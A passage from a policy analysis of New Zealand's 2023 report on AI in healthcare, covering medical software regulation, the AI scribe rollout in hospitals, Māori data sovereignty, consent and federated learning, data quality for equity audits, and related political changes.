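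The Medicines Act 1981 therefore still applies. It treats therapeutic software as a medical device, which the Ministry of Health's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) says leaves the software "not meaningfully regulated". Suppliers notify a database of their products, but nobody assesses whether the products are safe or work. The ministry thinks it highly likely that some suppliers, including makers of apps that claim to diagnose melanoma, don't notify the database. When the report called the retinal software THEIA "registered as a medical device in New Zealand", it may have meant only that THEIA was listed there. New Zealand also doesn't require suppliers to report harm from such software, so officials had to cite Australian figures, in which software faults accounted for over 20% of device recalls between 2015 and 2020. Those figures don't show how often the faults injured patients.

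A Medical Products Bill is to replace the 1981 Act. Officials considered three ways to handle software: regulate it like any other device, exempt low-risk products from authorisation, or require authorisation for all products but make it easier to get for low-risk ones. They preferred the third, which would let makers of low-risk software declare for themselves that it meets the standards. Products that trusted overseas regulators have approved would also have a shorter route to authorisation. Cabinet agreed the settings for software on 28 July 2025, according to the Ministry of Health.

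The ministry's analysis also describes how regulators abroad classify the risk of software by how soon clinicians will act on its output and how serious the patient's condition is. Software that guides immediate treatment of a critical illness would rank highest, and software that informs long-term care for a minor condition would rank lowest. A scale like this could have defined the levels in Principle 10.

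The proposals resemble the 2023 report in matching regulation to risk, but the ministry credits international practice and decades of consultation, so there is no evidence here that the report influenced them. It could have done so through Tim Vines, the manager who signed the analysis, who appears to be the Tim Vines whom the office thanked as a member of its reference group.

At a conference on 30 June 2026, Vines said that the government would not introduce the bill before the November election (McBeth, 2026, *New law regulating AI and SaMD in force late 2029 at earliest*). The ministry's indicative plan was to introduce it in early 2027 and have it passed by the end of that year, followed by a two-year transition. Rules for medical software would then start more than three years later than under the repealed Act.

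Costello confirmed in May that the Medical Products Bill would cover diagnosis, treatment guidance and disease monitoring but not AI scribes or clinical administration systems, according to McBeth (2026), in *Medical Products Bill to introduce risk-based framework for software and AI regulation*. Vines added that a scribe that began to suggest diagnoses or treatments would probably come under the new law. This boundary is workable for a regulator, but it depends on the software's purpose rather than on how much harm a mistake could do. It would exempt a scribe that records the wrong dose but cover an app that correctly identifies a harmless mole. The repealed Act applied only to software with a therapeutic purpose, so it would probably have excluded ordinary scribes too, and its repeal matters far more for diagnostic tools.

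### The workshop of April 2024

Before the repeal, officials and experts met in Wellington on 11 April 2024, the day of the report's public symposium, to decide what to do with the report. According to *AI in Healthcare Workshop* (2024), a summary written by participants from the Ministry of Health, the group working on governance thought existing arrangements were poorly equipped to manage AI with regard to the Treaty, equity, data and monitoring. The group also thought governance had to extend beyond public hospitals, since government bodies did not regulate important parts of private healthcare and general practice.

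The group on regulation said that New Zealand regulated medicines formally but medical technology poorly, relying mainly on the responsibility of individual practitioners. This bears on principle 17, because practitioner liability works better when someone else has already tested the product. The report was written in the expectation that the new regulator would ensure such testing.

Participants also asked whether the public health sector was being "too risk-averse", a question the summary leaves open. Parts of the health sector already made extensive use of an AI scribe called Nabla Copilot. The public system had not authorised large language models for consultations or for writing reports, and had told its organisations not to use many AI tools, even for some office work, because it was unclear whether people's data would be secure. Different incentives may explain part of the gap. A practice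 that adopts a scribe keeps the time saved and risks its own patients' records, whereas a national agency could expose records across the country. That risk justified a security review before adoption, but not an indefinite wait, particularly when doctors were short of time.

The workshop ended with three actions that the ministry described as immediately implementable:

- A cross-agency work programme, already under way, should include a regulatory framework for AI.
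- Health New Zealand and the ministry should run a joint programme, starting from their existing work on precision health and the AI advisory group.
- Officials should talk to universities about an AI centre of excellence in the form of a virtual network.

The last was a more modest version of recommendation 20, which proposed a Centre of Research Excellence for AI in healthcare. The centre's research strategy would have been based on the health system's needs, the country's research capacity, likely impact, time to deployment and ease of adoption. Participants thought a virtual centre could start quickly and cheaply. They criticised existing research funding as slow to adapt and not clearly directed at health goals or commercial use. Funding for such centres was already uncertain. According to the panel's August 2023 minutes, a comparable centre for medical technology had lost its national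 funding and was relying on its university and Callaghan Innovation, a government agency.

### AI scribes in public hospitals

Health New Zealand later changed its position on scribes. After privacy and security reviews and a review by the AI advisory group, it endorsed the enterprise version of Heidi for its staff, but not the free version. The group has also endorsed other suppliers. The agency therefore assessed the software before use, as principle 5 requires, though through a group it had set up before the report existed. eHealthNews.nz reported that the reviews covered privacy, cybersecurity and data sovereignty. It did not mention the accuracy of the notes, although the group's checklist has a section on testing.

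Ten clinicians tried the AI scribe for two months in the emergency department at Hawke's Bay, according to eHealthNews.nz. Whanganui also took part in the pilot. Doctors using the scribe saw one more patient per shift on average. In October 2025 Simeon Brown, the health minister, announced a national rollout with an initial 1,000 licences, and by March 2026 every emergency department had access. In a staff survey at Middlemore Hospital in Auckland, 80% said the tool improved productivity or efficiency and 84% said it improved their experience and wellbeing on shift, according to RNZ's *AI scribe tool being used in emergency departments* (2026).

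This evidence is encouraging, and better than the staff impressions that Mercy Radiology had to offer in 2023, but it is still thin. The ten volunteers may be keener on the software than their colleagues, and a busier or quieter two months could change how many patients they see. The company's figure is also hard to reconcile with the pilot's. Saving 13 minutes a note would free more than two hours for a doctor who writes ten notes a shift, which should be enough time to see more than one extra patient. Doctors may have used the rest of the time to check drafts, do other work or take a proper break, all of which could be worthwhile, or the software may have saved less time in emergency departments than in the company's trials.

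None of these headline figures measures errors. Under principle 12, the agency would continually audit accuracy and bias and communicate the results well. Under principle 10, nobody could relax supervision without the same figures. An audit would not be hard to design. Reviewers could compare a random sample of signed notes with notes that doctors wrote unaided and, where patients agree, with the recordings.

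The need for one is growing. eHealthNews.nz reported that Health New Zealand has raised the number of emergency department users to 1,250 and is seeking approval for more than 1,000 further licences, mostly for mental health teams. In a psychiatric assessment, the patient's exact words can matter as much as any test result, and a fluent summary can leave them out without looking wrong. The results from emergency departments can't show how often that would happen in psychiatric assessments.

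## Proposals on health data, equity and Māori data sovereignty, and what became of them

Developers need health records to train and test medical AI, so whoever controls the records has a large say in which tools get built. The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor treated data about Māori as taonga, something treasured that the Crown has treaty duties to protect. The first four principles in its report build on that idea:

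- Principle 1 calls Māori data a taonga, subject to Māori data sovereignty. It recognises individual and collective rights, including those of whānau (extended families), hapū (the kin groups they form) and iwi (the larger tribes).
- Principle 2 is that all AI systems will embed Māori leadership, decision-making and governance, from inception to monitoring.
- Principle 3 affirms the right of Māori to self-determination and to live by their own values and practices.
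- Principle 4 is that AI systems will support equity in health and disability outcomes for Māori.

The treaty of 1840 gave the Crown the right to govern and left Māori with tino rangatiratanga, or authority over their lands, resources and people. It doesn't mention data. The link comes from Wai 2522, the Waitangi Tribunal's inquiry into a trans-Pacific trade agreement. The Tribunal found that mātauranga Māori is a taonga that can inform and generate data, and that data can record it. Some data can therefore be taonga, but the Tribunal could not determine whether all data are. Principle 1 omits that qualification. The Tribunal's reasoning easily covers a database of an iwi's medicinal plants, but extending it to a blood pressure reading from a hospital monitor needs further argument.

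Te Kāhui Raraunga, an organisation that works on data for iwi leaders, offers a broader basis. Its 2023 Māori data governance model came from a partnership between iwi leaders and Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, and more than two years of consultation. The model defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information that is "about, from or connected to Māori", which includes the blood pressure reading. Māori data sovereignty means the inherent rights and interests Māori have in how anyone collects, owns and applies such data. The model emphasises collective rights, whereas New Zealand's health standards focus on the individual.

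The report also cites a 2022 Supreme Court judgment that recognised tikanga as part of the common law, and the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights, which New Zealand endorsed in 2010. Both strengthen the general case for Māori authority, but neither specifies whose approval a hospital needs before it shares a set of scans.

The report's Recommendation 14 proposes that agencies develop frameworks for AI in partnership with iwi, hapū, whānau and Māori organisations, then assess how far the results uphold the treaty. Recommendation 15 proposes forums on how to apply Māori data sovereignty, including tikanga for collecting, classifying, storing and using data, and measures of health chosen by Māori communities. Recommendation 16, which repeats part of Recommendation 14 almost word for word, calls for training more Māori in data science, healthcare and governance.

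### A data set without names

Suppose a company asks Health New Zealand for 200,000 retinal photographs to train software that detects eye disease. Staff remove the names, addresses and patient numbers. Privacy law protects information about identifiable people, so the release may comply if nobody can work out whose eyes the photographs show. The report warns that AI makes re-identification easier, so removing these details protects patients less over time.

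Suppose that 6,000 of the photographs show members of one iwi. Some of the people the office consulted believe that de-identified data still have a whakapapa (ancestry) and need appropriate tikanga. On this view, deleting a name doesn't end the relationship between the data and the family they came from, and the iwi can still ask who will profit and where the photographs will go. Whakapapa aside, the iwi also has reason to be concerned about insurance. If the software showed that its members had an unusually high risk of kidney disease, an insurer could use the finding against all of them without identifying anyone.

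De-identification can make the iwi's claim harder to honour, because if staff delete tribal affiliations, nobody can tell which 6,000 photographs the iwi should have a say over. Keeping the affiliations, however, makes members of a small hapū easier to identify.

It is also unclear who should decide on the group's behalf. A patient may belong to several iwi, or may welcome a use that the iwi's leaders reject. The office heard that work to resolve such tensions within te ao Māori (the Māori world) was continuing. Its story about Jade, a GP in 2035, describes one possible arrangement, in which her patient Hēmi can opt in to sharing data with his whānau or his iwi. His relatives' GPs then receive general risk factors without his details. But Hēmi makes that choice alone, and his individual right to share data with a group is different from the group's right to decide.

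### What consent models and federated learning would solve

One of the two consent models the report suggests is dynamic consent, in which patients can change their preferences on an online platform. A woman whose photograph is in the data set could let the hospital use it but not the company. Withdrawing permission after the software has been trained would achieve less, because deleting the photograph does not remove what the software has learned from it. People without reliable internet access would also have less control, and the report notes that Māori and Pacific people are more likely to lack such access.

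Meta-consent lets people give or refuse general consent to past and future uses, so they don't have to answer repeated requests. This is more practical for a health system in which many developers want data. But a broad category that people agree to today may later cover uses nobody had imagined. Both models leave the decision with individual patients, so an iwi would need a separate approval process.

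Federated learning deals with a different problem, the risk of gathering sensitive records in one place. A central server sends a copy of the model to each hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and returns only the updated model. The server combines the updates and sends out the result for another round. In the simplest version, it takes an average weighted by the number of records at each site:

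w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here w is one of the model's internal numbers, and n is the number of records at a site. Suppose that two large hospitals have 60,000 and 30,000 records and a Māori health provider has 10,000. If training sets w to 0.2 at the first hospital, 0.3 at the second and 0.8 at the Māori provider, the weighted average is 0.29. The provider has kept all its records on site, but the shared model is much closer to the hospitals' versions than to the provider's.

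The report suggests that federated learning could be consistent with Māori data sovereignty, but describes research on the method as at an early stage. The method would help because a provider that keeps its own records can withdraw from later rounds of training. But it does not determine who owns the finished model, what the model may be used for, or who shares the profits. Model updates can also reveal information about the records used to produce them, so privacy still needs separate protection.

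### Māori authority and the limits of the commission

The report puts Māori authority first among its principles, yet its terms of reference excluded mātauranga Māori. These fit together poorly because Principle 3 describes self-determination as encapsulated within mātauranga Māori, and the 2023 governance model, which the report expects to play a key role for decision-makers, counts mātauranga as Māori data. The report also states that solutions to issues of significance to Māori as treaty partners are beyond its scope and its authors' mandate.

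This restraint is defensible, because an office serving the prime minister could hardly decide for Māori what Māori authority requires, even with Karaitiana Taiuru helping to write the principles. But it left agencies with firm principles but no procedure for applying them. According to the August 2023 minutes of the Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor, the panel discussed why data sovereignty was proving to be a challenge "when there are principles laid out". One possible reason, illustrated by the retinal photographs, is that a hospital can agree with all of principle 1 and still not know whom to ask.

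Principle 2 is difficult to apply in practice because it covers all AI systems from inception, while New Zealand buys much of its software from abroad, after the design is finished. Māori can govern how a hospital tests and uses these products, but it is too late for them to lead the design. If applied literally, the principle would exclude most imported tools.

Some of those consulted wanted to go further, and the report records a "strong sentiment" that the health sector should not use AI unless Māori outcomes would clearly improve. New medical technology tends to reach advantaged people first, so even a tool that should not harm Māori may widen the gap. The Tribunal had already found that the Crown breached the treaty by failing to address persistent Māori health inequities.

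The objection to a strict rule is that clear evidence usually comes from using a tool. Such a rule would also stop a scheduling system that saves money but has no measurable effect on anyone's health. A limited trial with Māori oversight, followed by a decision on wider use, would address much of the concern. The report instead adopts the softer wording of principle 4 and calls for ongoing monitoring. It does not specify what happens to a tool that helps other patients but leaves Māori outcomes unchanged.

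### Whether AI would narrow health gaps or widen them

The best evidence in the report that AI can reduce inequity concerns knee X-rays. In the United States, underserved groups report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays show the same severity of arthritis on the standard scale. When a team trained an AI on a diverse group of American patients, it found features in the X-rays that explained more of this difference in pain than the standard measures did. Many people had attributed the extra pain to something outside the knee, but researchers had developed the standard scale decades earlier in white British populations.

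The result matters because doctors use X-rays to help decide who needs treatment. If the scale overlooks damage that is more common in some groups, applying it consistently will still be unfair to them. The study shows that AI need not repeat the oversights in existing medical practice if its developers have suitable data, but not that treating the newly identified patients would relieve their pain. The American results also may not apply to Māori.

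New Zealand's data are a problem here. One study cited in the report estimated that health and disability data undercounted Māori by about 16%. How much this matters depends on the calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of 100,000 Māori and 5% of 400,000 other people have a disease, a gap of five percentage points. The records wrongly list 16% of Māori, sick and well alike, as non-Māori:

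| | Māori | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Cases and population both from health records | 10% | 5.2% | 4.8 points |
| Cases from health records, population from an accurate census | 8.4% | 5.4% | 3 points |

The undercount barely changes the gap if both figures come from the same records, but it makes the gap look two-fifths smaller if they come from different sources. In the 1980s and 1990s, misclassified ethnicity in death records similarly made the mortality gap between Māori and Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent) look smaller than it was. The example assumes that the misclassified people are typical. If they are sicker than average, even the comparison within one data set will be misleading.

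Researchers can also link health records to data on education, income and other matters through the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a national research database. They could link only 86.8% of the Ministry of Health's records to it, and about 1% of those links were probably wrong. Linkage rates differ between groups, and Pacific people have some of the lowest. The COVID-19 triage score had a related flaw, since its data under-represented people who struggled to get care.

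These figures show that the health system might not detect harm to Māori or Pacific patients from an AI tool, though they don't show that any particular tool has caused such harm. This seriously weakens principle 7, which gives priority to the health needs of disadvantaged groups, and principle 8, which requires ongoing audits of all AI for bias.

Recommendation 13 depends on the same data. It would require an equity and bias assessment before any AI tool is used in the public system, New Zealand-specific measures of the tool's performance for each group, and annual reporting. Recommendation 17 is to find and fix gaps in the data, plan for computing within the country, and consider how one person's consent affects whānau and communities. Recommendation 18 is to set clear rules on access to health data, including the use of national data sets to test AI. The report schedules all of this for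 the first two years, although the assessments will be unreliable until the data improve. Early assessments should therefore report how uncertain their results are for each group, which recommendation 13 doesn't require.

Even with better record-keeping, a community may be too small to supply enough data for its own model. It then has to contribute data to a general model if it wants that model to work for its members. Whether people agree to this depends a good deal on trust.

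### Public trust

In 2022, researchers sent a survey on the use of health data to 9,215 people on the New Zealand Health Survey's mailing list, and 2,575 (28%) completed it. Most respondents appeared comfortable with the use of their data, but some mistrusted the health system and others wanted to give specific consent. People who distrust official data collection are probably under-represented, because everyone on the list had a prior connection to a government health survey and most did not complete this one. The true level of comfort may therefore be lower.

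In a 2023 Ipsos poll, 31% of New Zealand respondents expected more use of AI to improve their own health over the next three to five years, compared with an average of 39% across 31 countries. The report cautions that the samples may not represent each country's population. The two surveys also measured different things, since someone may gladly share data for research and still doubt that AI will benefit them.

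*Maintaining patient trust as artificial intelligence’s role in healthcare grows* (Dobson, Stowell and Whittaker, 2026) gives more detail on what people want in return for sharing data, drawing on interviews with 63 patients and health professionals between October 2021 and February 2024. Participants wanted the New Zealand public to be the main beneficiary of any data sharing. They also wanted to be asked for consent where possible, however harmless the data seemed, and they trusted universities and local organisations more than commercial or overseas ones. Their conditions included Māori representation in developing AI tools and Māori governance over how those tools are used.

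About 13 of the 63 participants were Māori and four were Pacific people, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of concerns than of how common each one is. Dobson and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that 53% of New Zealanders trusted the health system to give them the best treatment. Although not about AI, this finding is relevant to the consent models because people who give broad consent rely on an institution to make later decisions well.

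### The closure of the Māori Health Authority

The Māori Health Authority (Te Aka Whai Ora) opened in July 2022, alongside Health New Zealand, to plan and fund services for Māori. Eight of the report's 22 recommendations gave it a possible role. National, the largest party in the new coalition, had campaigned on abolishing it, so its future was already in doubt when the office released the report. In February 2024, Parliament passed a law under urgency to abolish the authority. It closed on 30 June, and its work moved to Health New Zealand and the Ministry of Health.

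Shane Reti, then health minister, promised to focus on outcomes and to have decisions made as close as possible to the home and the hapū. The coalition also argued that public services should respond to need rather than race. The authority had existed for less than two years, too short to show whether it would improve Māori health, and a separate national agency was not the only way to give Māori more control. Critics saw its closure as the loss of a partner with real power. The Waitangi Tribunal found in *Hautupua*, its November 2024 report, that the Crown had breached treaty principles, in part by failing to consult Māori.

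The closure left Health New Zealand with a more awkward combination of roles in health data. It holds much of the data, wants the benefits of AI, and decides which tools its staff may use. Its AI advisory group includes Māori health expertise, but an advisory group is less independent than a separate authority. Regional iwi-Māori partnership boards survived the closure and could take on some of this work, if they had the staff to assess technical proposals.

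### Treaty policy, privacy and overseas hosting

A Cabinet Office circular of September 2024 directed agencies to target services by need and to make a strong analytical case before targeting an ethnic group. Ministers reasoned that ethnicity is an imprecise guide to need, since many Māori are healthy and many other people are not. The counter-argument is that ethnicity can indicate needs that income and address do not, such as those caused by worse treatment from clinicians. Principle 7 now needs stronger justification wherever it would give Māori priority. Recommendation 13 should be less affected, because checking whether software works equally well for Māori tests quality and gives nobody preferential treatment.

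A bill to redefine the principles of the treaty would have had wider effects, but Parliament voted it down in April 2025, with only the ACT party in favour. Changes to privacy law departed from the 2023 governance model by strengthening individual rights but not collective ones. Since May 2026, organisations that obtain personal information from a source other than the person concerned have generally had to tell that person. This requirement would not apply to the retinal photographs if they were truly anonymous.

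The report's strictest rule on data, in Principle 13, is that systems outside New Zealand law must not collect, define, store or process the health data of people in New Zealand. Under the same principle, the report suggests that locally developed generative AI might work with overseas commercial AI, which would be difficult if patient information reached the foreign system.

Whether an overseas-hosted tool complies with Principle 13 depends on what "subject to New Zealand law" means. The Privacy Act can apply to a foreign company that does business in New Zealand, so on a loose reading a server in Sydney might pass. On a strict reading, New Zealand's courts must also be able to reach the company in practice. If the server's owner is American, moving it to Auckland doesn't put the data beyond the reach of United States law, which can compel American companies to hand over data they control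 abroad. Principle 13 doesn't, however, require New Zealand law to be the only law that applies.

Health New Zealand considered data sovereignty before it approved the Australian AI scribe Heidi. That goes further than a simple privacy check, but approval alone does not establish that a product meets principle 13. An assessor would need to know where the software processes each recording, which subcontractors handle it, and which governments could demand access to it. For Māori data sovereignty, the assessor would also need to know whether Māori had any authority over the decision, which local hosting does not establish.

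The language of data sovereignty is still in use after the closure of the office that promoted it. In February 2026 Bealing called the 2023 report a roadmap and repeated its point that partnership with Māori was a chance for global leadership. Dobson and colleagues recommend that New Zealanders' health data "should be protected as taonga" and that the commitment to Māori data sovereignty continue. Two of the three authors hold positions at Health New Zealand, and one, Robyn Whittaker, sat on the 2023 panel, so this is partly the same group restating its view. They extend the term taonga to all New Zealanders' data, which may win wider support but could blur the specific claim that Māori make under the treaty.

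The politics may change again. Rātana's *'Another long three years'* (2026) reported that many Māori had hoped the November election would remove a government whose policies some saw as anti-Māori. According to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026), final results on 27 November left the coalition short of a majority, so Luxon needed the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power.
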